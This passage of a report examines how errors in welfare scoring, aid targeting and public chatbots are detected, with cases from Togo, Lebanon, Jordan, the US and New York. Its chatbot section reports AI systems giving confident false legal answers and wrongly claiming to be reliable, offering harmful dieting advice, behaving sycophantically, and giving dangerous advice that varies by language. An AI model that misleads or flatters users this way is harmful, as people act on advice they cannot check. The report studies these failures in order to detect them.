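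The Spanish government was more worried about hackers than about false applications. One of its experts warned that attackers could use flaws in BOSCO's code to reach applicants' personal data or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The Supreme Court agreed that disclosure can carry risks, but said that designers can generally foresee them and that outside scrutiny can help to find and fix flaws. It reasoned that if a hypothetical risk were enough to justify withholding code, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public system. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) points out that Spanish law also requires a partial release where only some of the material is sensitive.

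Secrecy can also make it hard to check the figures that operators use to justify it. The Swedish agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year in this benefit, and that parents had obtained 800 million of it by deliberate fraud. The agency had not investigated their intent. It counted any application with two or more incorrectly paid days as fraudulent, a rule that covered nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a cut-off of four days would reduce this share to just over 6%. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two days, saying that this too would help fraudsters.

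Amsterdam allowed testing without releasing personal data. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own records and returned only the totals. An operator could use the same arrangement to keep a model's thresholds secret. But the outsider has to trust the operator's numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that Amsterdam had altered any, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

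### Which systems outsiders get to test

Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Their first investigation centred on Rotterdam because it was the only one of dozens of cities to release its model. Amsterdam was also unusually open. So which models are best documented depends partly on which operators cooperate, and those models can't show how common bias is in others. Officials elsewhere may have noticed that Rotterdam's openness led to international criticism, which the cities that refused avoided.

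The results are often old by the time they appear. The Swedish data was seven years old at publication, and the agency refused to supply anything newer. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so the findings strictly apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

Access also depends on national law. The Spanish ruling does not bind other countries, and FSFE describes a Dutch case where a volunteer could not get even the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates. Journalists in Ireland increasingly have to pay for information requests. Civio spent seven years in litigation to examine one program, which few charities can afford.

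Outsiders may also overlook systems that seem too simple to be newsworthy. For two decades, more than 100 Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet and a short script to estimate benefit recipients' fraud risk, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. People with high scores often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits, long before journalists obtained the spreadsheet and reconstructed its calculations.

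## How do errors come to light in humanitarian triage and aid targeting?

Governments in poor countries have no income records for most people, who farm or work informally. An operator that wants to pay the poorest therefore has to estimate who they are, usually with a proxy means test. Surveyors ask a few thousand households in detail what they consume, and note traits that are easier to observe, such as the number of children, the kind of roof and whether there is a motorcycle. A statistician then builds a formula that predicts consumption from those traits. The operator applies the formula to everyone who might qualify and pays those with the lowest predicted consumption first, until it reaches a set cutoff or runs out of money.

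Suppose six households apply, the poverty line is $2 a day per person, and there is money for two households (the figures are invented).

| Household | Real consumption | Predicted consumption | Paid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1.00 | $1.70 | No |
| B | $1.30 | $1.20 | Yes |
| C | $1.60 | $1.90 | No |
| D | $1.90 | $2.10 | No |
| E | $2.40 | $1.50 | Yes |
| F | $3.00 | $2.80 | No |

Four of the six households are poor, but the money covers only two, so even a perfect formula would have left out C and D. This formula also paid E instead of A, so three of the four poor households got nothing.

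A is the poorest, but she can't know that the formula made a mistake. She knows what she eats, but not her predicted score, where the cut-off fell or how much E really consumes. She gets the same refusal as C and D, whom even a perfect formula would have refused. If all three complain, the operator can't tell from their complaints who was refused because of an error in the formula and who was refused because the budget was too small.

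### Togo measures its errors with a survey

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, after lockdowns stopped many people from working. People registered by dialling a code on a mobile phone and received about $10 every two weeks through it. The first phase paid informal workers in and around the capital, whom the government identified by the occupation they gave when registering to vote. In the second phase, run with the charity GiveDirectly, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. It had enough money for 29% of the people in those cantons.

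*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped Togo's government choose who would receive aid. They used estimates of wealth from satellite images to identify the poorest cantons. They then used a machine-learning model to predict how poor each phone subscriber was from usage records supplied by Togo's two phone companies. They trained the model on a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers, which the national statistics institute carried out in September 2020.

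The researchers used the same survey to test each method, calculating how many of the poorest 29% of people surveyed it would have missed. They did the same for a hypothetical nationwide programme, using interviews the institute held in people's homes in 2018 and 2019.

| Method of choosing | Poorest 29% missed, rural Novissi | Poorest 29% missed, nationwide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
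| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than anything else the government could have used at the time, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach. The first phase's rule would have done worse than a lottery, though it was designed to help city workers who had lost their income rather than the poorest villagers. Nationwide, paying all agricultural workers would have been slightly more accurate than using the phone model. A full household register with a well-calibrated proxy means test would have cut the share missed to 37%, but Togo had no such register.

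The 53% figure is less reliable than it looks because the phone survey was too short to measure consumption. The researchers instead estimated each person's poverty from other answers, using a formula that captures roughly 48% of the variation in consumption, so the 53% comes from comparing one estimate with another. The nationwide figures are more reliable in this respect because the home interviews did measure consumption.

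The percentages also omit people the programme could not afford to help, because the researchers counted only the poorest 29% as people it should have reached. More than half of Togo's population lives below the international poverty line. If the same was true in the 100 cantons, which were the poorest in the country, even a perfect ranking would have left out over 40% of the people below the line.

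Many people never registered, so the model could not rank them. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest people registered at the same rate as everyone else, and the model then identified 47% of them, Novissi reached about 14% of the poorest voters (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). A flawless model would have raised this only to about 29%. These estimates are rough because the causes of exclusion overlap.

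A survey of phone subscribers leaves out people without phones. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone, but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to miss women than men, but that result covers only households with a phone number on record.

These errors came to light because somebody surveyed a sample of people about their lives, whether or not they had complained, and compared their answers with the model's ranking. None of the figures relied on complaints, and a farmer the model rejected could not have guessed that her pattern of calls had made her look better off than her neighbours. The researchers were assessing their own system, which is a reason for some caution, but the results they published were not flattering.

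Such a check also has to be repeated. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months out of date, the share of correct selections fell by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over choosing by district. A later trial by the same team, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), compared people randomly chosen to receive Novissi payments with others who were not. Surveys showed that the money improved food security and mental health, but predictions from phone records did not show a similar improvement. An operator that relied on phone data to monitor the programme would have missed these improvements, and might also have missed a deterioration.

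### Appeals in Lebanon

For several years, refugees in Lebanon could ask for a review of decisions about their cash aid. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the World Food Programme (WFP) give monthly cash to Syrian families there. According to WFP's *Joint Cash Assistance Operation for Basic Needs*, the agencies use a yearly survey of refugees and UNHCR's database to build a formula that scores each family's vulnerability. They then select families, starting with the most vulnerable, until the money runs out. In 2023 they also chose some families by category, such as those with several disabled members.

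Nine in ten Syrian refugees in Lebanon needed humanitarian help in 2023. The agencies supported about 267,000 families at some point that year, but a funding shortage forced them to cut the number by about 30% in December, to 176,700. A family that lost its payments that month may have been at least as poor as before, and the formula may have scored it correctly.

In 2018 the agencies introduced a Grievance Redress Mechanism through which families could appeal. In 2023 it added 13,500 families, 5% of all those assisted, who would otherwise have received nothing. This figure is a poor measure of the formula's errors because UNHCR says it reserved a portion of the places for families who appealed, so the number who succeeded depended partly on how many places the agencies had set aside. Calculating a success rate would also require the number who applied. UNHCR has interviewed a random sample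 of the families added through appeals, which can show how they are faring but not whether the agencies were right to turn the others down.

For payments from June to August 2026, the agencies again used a formula, along with other criteria such as living in an area badly affected by the recent conflict. Families could not appeal this time. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) gives two reasons: the cycle was short, and far more families were vulnerable than the agencies could afford to help. The agencies preferred to spend all the money on as many families as possible from the start.

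There is some logic in this, because when the budget is fixed, a family that wins an appeal takes money that could have gone to another, and places held back for appeals stay empty until the appeals are over. But a family with an out-of-date record, perhaps one whose main earner had just died, lost its formal way to get the selection changed. UNHCR still asks refugees to report deaths and births, and the agencies reassess families periodically, so they might correct the record in time for a later cycle, though not for that summer's payments. The agencies also lost information about their own formula. For example, a cluster of appeals from widows might have revealed that it was scoring them badly.

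### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan's National Aid Fund, a government body, runs a cash programme for citizens called Takaful, with World Bank funding. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the fund first removes applicants who fail basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian citizen at the head of the household. It then ranks the rest using 57 indicators of income and wealth, drawn from an application form and the records of 37 government agencies. In the first half of 2022, over 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Those who missed out learned by text message or online that they were "not among the poorest".

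The fund would not release the full list of indicators or their weights, but it explained some of them. A car less than five years old disqualifies a family, and an older one counts against them. Using more electricity can also lower a family's chances, because the fund assumes that richer households use more. Human Rights Watch points out that poor families may use more electricity because they live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. In Burbaita, a village in one of the country's poorest areas, a woman whose family had lost its payments said they used their car to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the diesel.

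Another problem affects Jordanian women married to foreigners. Their husbands and children are usually not citizens, and the formula counts only Jordanian members of a household, so it generally treats a family of five as one person. Accurate records would not correct this mistake, because it is in the rule itself. Hiba, a mother of three, told Human Rights Watch that when she appealed, an official explained that her children were not Jordanian. Such explanations are unusual. Another woman in the same position appealed online, and the fund upheld its decision without giving a reason.

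The application form may have concealed some errors. Applicants, and shop workers who filled in forms for a fee, said the website rejected anyone who reported spending more than they earned. The fund said the limit was about 20% above income, and that it had introduced it after many people reported large expenses and no income. Either limit can exclude people who live on credit or help from relatives, which is common among the poor. Abdelhameed, a café worker in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month (about $353) and spent more than that, and his siblings abroad sometimes made up the difference. He got his application through by reporting lower expenses. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had altered their figures, so an auditor who later checked such a file would find income and spending that matched.

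Between January and October 2022 the fund received about 100,000 appeals, which it attributed to its tighter conditions. Human Rights Watch calculated that each of the 107 staff working on Takaful would have had to handle 934 appeals, even if all of them had done nothing else. The fund said it had responded to 98% of grievances. It is not known how many of the 100,000 appeals led to a payment, so they are evidence of a great deal of dissatisfaction but only weak evidence of how often the formula was wrong.

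Many people who could have appealed did not try, or gave up. Misha'al, who lives in the town of Dhiban, went to his local social development office when his payments stopped. Staff sent him to another office about 90 minutes away, where he found dozens of people ahead of him and went home. Human Rights Watch collected 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups about Takaful, and 57 of them contained questions about the appeals process, such as whether the writer was allowed to appeal at all.

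Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 people or families who had applied for Takaful, along with officials, charities and others. The interviews are enough to show how particular rules go wrong, but not to estimate an error rate, because the applicants were not a random sample. The organisation also wants Jordan to replace targeting with benefits for everyone in groups such as children and the elderly, so it had a reason to look for failures. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty. Both could be right, because a formula can direct most of the money to poor people while treating some kinds of family unfairly. Only a published survey of refused applicants would show how many it wrongly excludes.

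The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) describes an expansion of Takaful from 85,000 households in 2021 to about 170,000 by 2023, and a proposal to add 30,000 more in 2024 and 2025. More funded places will reduce the exclusions that a tight budget causes, but they won't help a family that the formula ranks as far better off than it is, or the refugees in Jordan, whom the programme does not cover.

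### A questionnaire for homeless people

Triage means deciding whom to help first when there is not enough help for everyone. American communities that receive federal homelessness funding must assess people in a standard way, and many chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released it in 2013, and it became the most widely used such tool in the United States. It uses no machine learning. An outreach worker or volunteer asks a list of questions on topics like health, drug use, debts and violence, and adds up the points.

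In the second version, a single adult could score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more pointed to permanent housing with support, 4 to 7 to temporary help with rent, and a lower score to no housing help. Local agencies could add their own criteria, but a point or two could make a large difference. For example, a woman whose full history would score 9 might score 7 because she doesn't want to tell an interviewer she has just met, in a crowded shelter, about her drug use and having been assaulted. Nothing on the form would show that two points are missing, and she may not know that her answers determine her place in the queue.

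Researchers found the problems by analysing many people's scores. Brown, Cummings and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the VI-SPDAT in real-world implementation*, used one community's records and found weaknesses in how consistent the scores were and what they measured. A person's score did not predict whether they would return to homeless services, but the type of housing they received did. In *Coordinated Entry Systems* (2019), Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues examined assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. White people were more likely than people of colour to score high enough for the most intensive help. Race predicted results on 11 of the questionnaire's 16 subscales, most of which favoured white respondents.

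A racial gap in scores does not by itself prove that the questionnaire ranked anyone wrongly, because the groups might have had different needs. But there was no good evidence that a higher score meant greater need, and the gap had other plausible explanations. Some questions depend on a person having seen a doctor, and people who distrust officials may disclose less.

OrgCode announced the tool's phase-out in December 2020, about seven years after its release and more than two years after the first of these studies. The announcement did not end the tool's use, because each community decided for itself what to do next. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in 2023 that Los Angeles's scoring system, based on the VI-SPDAT, still gave Black and Latino people lower priority than white people.

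Allegheny County in Pennsylvania had already replaced the questionnaire in 2020 with a statistical model that uses public records to predict outcomes such as frequent emergency department visits and time in jail. Under this model, the woman in the shelter would no longer lose points for keeping quiet, but she might lose them for having rarely used the services that create records, and she would be even less able to notice that this had happened.

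### Newer uses of AI

Novissi is still the best-documented use of machine learning to decide who gets humanitarian aid, but there are others. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022, GiveDirectly used poverty data and a Google tool that looks for storm damage in aerial images to choose areas where it would offer residents $700. In the foreword to *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), two British officials write that AI already influences targeting, eligibility decisions and fraud detection in fragile places.

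There seem to be almost no public data on how often these newer systems fail, which doesn't mean that they work well. One reason for this gap may be that agencies don't always know which of their systems use AI. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now based on 70 interviews and two workshops, found that algorithms mostly enter aid agencies through updates and add-ons to software they already have. For example, if the supplier of a case-management system adds a feature that sorts requests by urgency, staff may start working from the top of the list without anyone having decided to adopt a triage system or arranged to check the requests ranked at the bottom.

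### Calls answered and errors corrected

Aid recipients can neither vote an agency out nor go elsewhere. Hotlines, help desks and surveys, which agencies call feedback mechanisms, are meant to make up for this. They can detect errors only if people know about them, can get through, and report something that staff then record as a possible error.

In Jordan, many people did not know that they could complain or how to do so. A survey of Takaful applicants in 2020, which Human Rights Watch cites, found that 75% did not know they could give feedback or complain about registration, and 67% had never heard of the helpline. In late 2021 an outside evaluator surveyed 485 people for a National Aid Fund report (2022). Among those who had not used the complaints system, 78% were unaware of the call centre. Only 6% of respondents knew they could complain online.

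Of those who had used the system, 19% could not reach an operator. The line closed at 3 p.m., and callers paid for the call. Those who got through were mostly happy, and 97% said the call had helped them receive aid. However, the evaluator describes this as a survey of the fund's beneficiaries, so it would mostly miss the people most worth asking, those whom the fund had wrongly turned away.

Three-quarters of callers asked about their eligibility, and 5% rang to complain. But someone who asks why she isn't eligible may well be reporting an error. British parents who rang the tax office about their stopped Child Benefit were doing the same, though few of their calls were recorded as complaints. Even if an operator answers the question well, the fund learns nothing about its formula unless somebody later examines all such calls together. The evaluator recommended doing this by analysing repeated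 questions and recurring concerns.

The fund's system recorded when staff opened and closed each complaint but not how they resolved it, and callers were unsure of the outcome. A manager could therefore truthfully report that staff had closed nearly every complaint, even if they had changed no decisions. Human Rights Watch similarly objected that the fund's 98% response rate did not show whether staff had addressed people's complaints.

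A common criticism of feedback mechanisms is that agencies treat collecting feedback as accountability. The 2023 figures from Lebanon illustrate the risk. In a chapter on accountability, WFP reports that WFP and UNHCR call centres answered 1.4 million calls and that UNHCR received 33,712 emails about cash assistance. About a third of the calls to WFP were requests for assistance, and 17% were claims about the programme. These figures show that the lines were open and busy. The 13,500 families who gained assistance through appeals are better evidence of accountability, because the agencies changed a decision in response.

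Call volume is still useful to know, since an agency can't find errors through a hotline that nobody uses. But an agency that wants to find errors should also count how many decisions it changed, for which kinds of family, and why. It can then ring a random sample of people it refused, as Telangana's call centre rang farmers, to find out how many had good grounds to appeal but never did.

### Why a national court may be unable to help

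People in Australia, Arkansas and India went to court when everything else had failed. A refugee in Lebanon who believes the formula has produced an unfair result for her generally can't sue. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN and its property from every form of legal process unless the UN waives its immunity. UNHCR and WFP, as parts of the UN system, share this protection. A judge therefore can't order them to disclose how they weighted the formula, as Arkansas officials had to explain theirs, or to recheck the families they dropped, as India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to do. National data protection authorities face the same obstacle.

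UNHCR's immunity is meant to stop hostile governments from using lawsuits to obtain its records or block aid to people they dislike. Those records include the names and addresses of people who have fled governments and armed groups, and UNHCR often works in countries whose courts are not independent.

The treaty tries to fill the gap by requiring the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes. But the UN has a lot of influence over which disputes qualify. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court held that the UN was still immune from suit. A family that has lost $125 a month is in a much weaker position than the Haitian victims, because it would first have to show that it had a legal right to the money.

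Immunity doesn't cover the whole sector. Ordinary charities have to obey the law of the countries they work in, and the National Aid Fund is answerable to Jordan's courts. UN agencies have their own inspectors and data protection policies, and donor governments can attach conditions to their grants, but these safeguards depend on the agency or its funders choosing to act. Usually, a refugee can ask them to look into her case but can't compel them to.

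### Three proposals from 2026

SAFE AI, by McElhinney and colleagues, is the most comprehensive framework. A humanitarian network, the Alan Turing Institute and a consultancy developed it with British government funding. It covers every stage of an aid organisation's project, from defining the problem to monitoring the finished system. At each stage, staff record the risks, decisions and safeguards on a Transparency Card that outsiders can inspect. Contracts with suppliers should give the organisation a right to audit the system. People should be told when AI shapes decisions about them and have a way to challenge the result.

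Lebanon's 2026 payments are a useful test case, although the agencies' formula may not count as AI. The agencies told refugees that they had used a mathematical formula but offered no way to appeal against the selection, so they met only the first of those two expectations. SAFE AI could not have made them offer an appeal, because it creates no binding duties and provides no certification. For now, organisations apply it to themselves. An independent audit function is planned for a second phase, which still needs investment. By its own description, the framework is the foundation for assurance, "not assurance itself".

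Coppi focuses on how agencies buy software. Choosing the cheapest product that met a specification worked tolerably well when the product stayed the same after purchase, but a cloud service can change every month. He proposes that agencies assume any outside system they can't inspect may contain algorithms, and that legal, security and programme staff keep reviewing it after the purchase. This addresses a weakness, because an agency can't look for errors in a feature it doesn't know it has. But the review takes staff time, and Coppi calls the sector's funding situation catastrophic. Many small charities also rely on free licences from large technology companies, so they have little power to demand an inspection.

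The third proposal is a guide for the people affected, *How to hold organizations accountable for their use of digital technology*, from CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language barriers. It lists questions to ask an aid organisation, warning signs of unsafe technology and steps for making a complaint, and includes a template letter. According to the guide, the data protection standards that most international aid organisations follow let people ask for a human to review a decision that a computer made alone. It also suggests complaining to the organisation's headquarters, its donor or a national regulator if the local office does nothing.

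The guide could help people who don't know they are allowed to complain, who were a large majority in Jordan's 2020 survey. But it overstates their legal protection when it says that humanitarian organisations must comply with the data protection laws of the countries where they operate. This is true of most charities but not of UN agencies, which run some of the largest targeting systems. A refugee who followed this advice and took a complaint about UNHCR to a national regulator could wait months to learn that the regulator had no power over the agency. The guide also can't help the woman in household A, from the example at the start. She may know all her rights and still have no reason to suspect that the formula wrongly ranked her household below another family.

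No published results appear to show that any of the three proposals has uncovered an error in a working aid programme. The most direct test would be to survey random samples of refused families in places that had adopted one of the proposals and places that had not, then compare the share of wrongful refusals that agencies had found and reversed.

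## What changes when the system is a chatbot or writing assistant?

A family denied aid by a formula at least knows that it got nothing, but someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out, because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. For example, a landlord who doesn't know whether he has to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers might ask a city's chatbot. If it wrongly answers no, he has little reason to doubt it.

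The tenant the landlord turns away is harmed, but she never saw his conversation with the chatbot. No official made a decision about her, so she has nothing to appeal against. The next landlord to ask may get the right answer, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and a small change in the question can alter the reply. An adviser who tries to reproduce the error could easily conclude that it never happened.

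A writing assistant's errors end up in documents that carry someone else's name. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes asylum seekers who rely on machine translation for their applications because there is too little money for human translators. Officials then often refuse the applications over "inconsistencies" that the software introduced. The applicant learns that she was refused, but if she can't read the translation, she can't see why her account seemed to change.

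Chatbots also make one part of detection easier, because the operator can keep every question and answer, including those nobody complained about. A housing charity that finds a wrong answer about notice periods can search its records for other tenants who received it, and correct the advice if it has a way to reach them.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules, drawing on more than 2,000 official web pages. The Markup tested it with questions that have clear legal answers and published the results jointly with two local newsrooms. According to the chatbot, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash and employers could take workers' tips. All three answers were wrong, except that landlords can refuse vouchers in some small buildings where they live.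 The reporters found similar errors in other languages.

The Markup's staff also asked the same question more than once. One reporter had received the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members asked separately, all ten got the wrong one. Repeating a question helps because a chatbot may get it wrong only some of the time. If it answers wrongly in 30% of conversations, a single test has a 70% chance of missing the fault, while ten independent tests have about a 3% chance of all missing it (0.7¹⁰).

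The investigation came out on 29 March 2024. Four days later Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Even a consistent warning would have done little for the tenants and workers, who had no reason to visit the page.

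The city improved some answers, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to general questions about government services. That December, the New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. A question about a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, but it worked when they wrote "5 year old kid" instead. The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language.

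The city replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the city had divided by the wrong total, and that dividing by the number of questions people asked would give between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, so 95% accuracy would mean about 110 bad answers in two months, and 85% would mean about 330.

The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, while looking for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the press investigation and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that his government had begun to embrace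 other uses of AI by July.

The first public warning therefore took about half a year. Official recognition followed four days later, and the halt came another 22 months after that. The reporters showed that outsiders can find serious faults in a public chatbot without its code or records. But the city did not switch it off until a new mayor, who had no stake in his predecessor's project, wanted to save money.

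### Tessa's dieting advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Psychologists designed it to give only answers they had written in advance. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe the problems they met in building it for women at risk. Scripts stop a chatbot from inventing advice, but it can still pick the wrong script. In an example from *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa's reply began, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

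In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers, so the public was now using a different product from the one the psychologists had tested. Cass says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says that nobody told the charity and that it would have refused, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

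There were at least two warnings before the scandal. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had advised her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. That wording quickly disappeared. Cass says it came from the old scripts, but the psychologists deny this. Cass also says that early in 2023 NEDA reported a bad answer from the new feature and the company dealt with it at once. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident Cass means. Removing one sentence works for a script, but a generative model can give the same advice in other words.

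Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, tried Tessa in late May 2023 after hearing that NEDA was closing its human helpline. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and she made this public. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that, by her account, NEDA officials called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post when she sent them screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason also got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

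Keeping a record of the conversation could have prevented the denial. Cass seems to have kept at least some conversations, since it cited a user's privacy when it declined to describe the earlier incident. But Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received harmful advice.

Ostroff, Maxwell and Conason all worked in the field. Maxwell thought the advice would sound harmless to most people, and someone with an eating disorder might even have welcomed it.

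### Why good ratings can mislead

The auditors and the city disagreed about MyCity's ratings as well as its accuracy. Of the 70 people who clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in July and August 2025, 50 clicked "thumbs down", which the auditors reported as 71% negative feedback. The city instead divided the 50 by the total number of answers and got around 2.25%. The city's figure is accurate only if everyone who didn't click was satisfied, and the auditors' figure covers only the few people who clicked.

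Neither figure measures errors. People are likely to mark down a reply that the chatbot has no information, because it is plainly useless. But a landlord who hopes to avoid voucher tenants may be pleased to be told, falsely, that he can turn them away. Ratings are therefore better at finding unhelpful answers than false answers that users like. OpenAI thought that training on such ratings had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

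Satisfaction can also be high among people who struggle to use the advice. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five chatbots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A survey asked over 800 farmers how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score (the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or less) averaged 60. Comparable services had scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Yet 33% of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand. That share would probably be higher among farmers in general, because 30% of those surveyed had a university or similar qualification and less educated farmers had more difficulty.

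Asking people what they did with the advice reveals more than a five-star rating. Half of the farmers who had not acted on it said they lacked supplies or money. But a farmer who followed a wrong planting date may blame the weather for a poor harvest. To find out whether the advice helped, researchers would have to compare farmers who were offered the chatbot with similar farmers who were not. Some of the organisations involved are preparing studies of yields.

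Such studies are expensive, and J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* recommends that funders ask to see tests of the model before they require such a study. The studies can also miss rare harm. If a chatbot raised the average harvest by 5% but recommended a banned pesticide in one answer out of 2,000, a study of harvests would show only the improvement.

### Experts who read the conversations

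The International Rescue Committee, an aid agency, runs Signpost, an information service that has reached more than 20 million people since 2015. In its early AI pilots, drafts met the agency's quality standards about 75% of the time, so staff had to check each answer before sending it. Their productivity still rose by nearly 70%. If a worker who used to answer 100 messages a day now answered 170, about 42 of the drafts would need correcting. Checking answers before they are sent protects the person who asked, while reading the logs can only reveal harm after it has happened. But the service can then send only as many answers as staff have time to read, and staff may start to skim if most drafts are good.

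Signpost assessed whether its chatbots' answers were sensitive to trauma, fit the person's needs, did no harm and set realistic expectations. It rejected the usual commercial measures of chatbot quality because they were built around business efficiency and the satisfaction of paying customers. Staff added the criterion about expectations after specialists in protecting vulnerable people noticed that the chatbots were giving orders in an authoritative tone, which they could see without anyone complaining. Accuracy was not a separate criterion, although Signpost thought the four covered some of the measures it had left out. A reviewer could therefore give full marks to a kind, clear and modest answer with an out-of-date address if she didn't check the address.

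Digital Green, a non-profit whose Farmer.Chat advises farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, has published more detail. Its reviewers have examined over 25,000 questions and answers, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). They score each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, and write corrections. Two people independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles any disagreement of more than one point. Answers the team has already scored make up 10% of the queue, to show whether reviewers are becoming stricter or more lenient. Reviewers agreed over 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on matters such as the choice between organic and chemical methods, where more than one answer can be right.

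Digital Green gives priority to common questions, unusual topics, earlier concerns and low-confidence answers. This is a sensible way to find and fix mistakes, but it gives less attention to confident mistakes on uncommon questions and can't produce an overall error rate. A random sample of 25,000 would be far more than enough to measure that rate. Adding a few hundred randomly chosen conversations to the current selection would help with both problems.

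Experts can also notice what an answer leaves out. A farmer reading "apply fertiliser appropriately" would see nothing false in it, but an expert would notice that the amount and timing are missing. Singh and colleagues broke verified answers into single facts, such as applying 60 kilograms of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice, and measured the share of those facts that a model's answers contained. Training a small model on such facts raised the share from 26.2% to 50.3%, so the better model still omitted about half of what the experts considered necessary. The experiment used questions from Bihar and did not measure the live service.

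### Test questions in the languages people use

An operator can also test a chatbot with prepared questions before any real person relies on it, but the wording has to resemble what people write. *MATRI* (2026) tested an Indian maternal-health assistant on 781 real questions from a WhatsApp service, with identifying details removed. Many were short and vague or mixed two languages, and some women did not say how far along they were. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated patients to test medical chatbots in Kenya, including one who writes brief, direct messages in a mixture of Swahili and English. Simulated patients can ask any number of dangerous questions without risk to anyone, but they will write only in ways their designers thought of.

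Voice services can introduce errors at more steps. In the systems Collis and colleagues describe, software typically transcribes a farmer's spoken Swahili, translates it into English, finds an answer, translates that back and reads it aloud. If the software confuses two crops in the first translation, the English log will contain a sensible answer to a question the farmer never asked. A reviewer would need the original recording to notice the mistake.

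Testing in several languages has exposed dangerous differences in chatbots' answers. In 2025, linguists from the translators' group Respond Crisis Translation and the research organisation Taraaz examined answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. They asked how an undocumented person who could not see a doctor should treat chest pain, night sweats and weight loss. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies and advised seeking medical care, but every answer in the other languages listed them. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. A tester working only in English could have missed the difference in medical advice, and one who knew Farsi but not the risks political refugees face could have missed the danger in the embassy advice.

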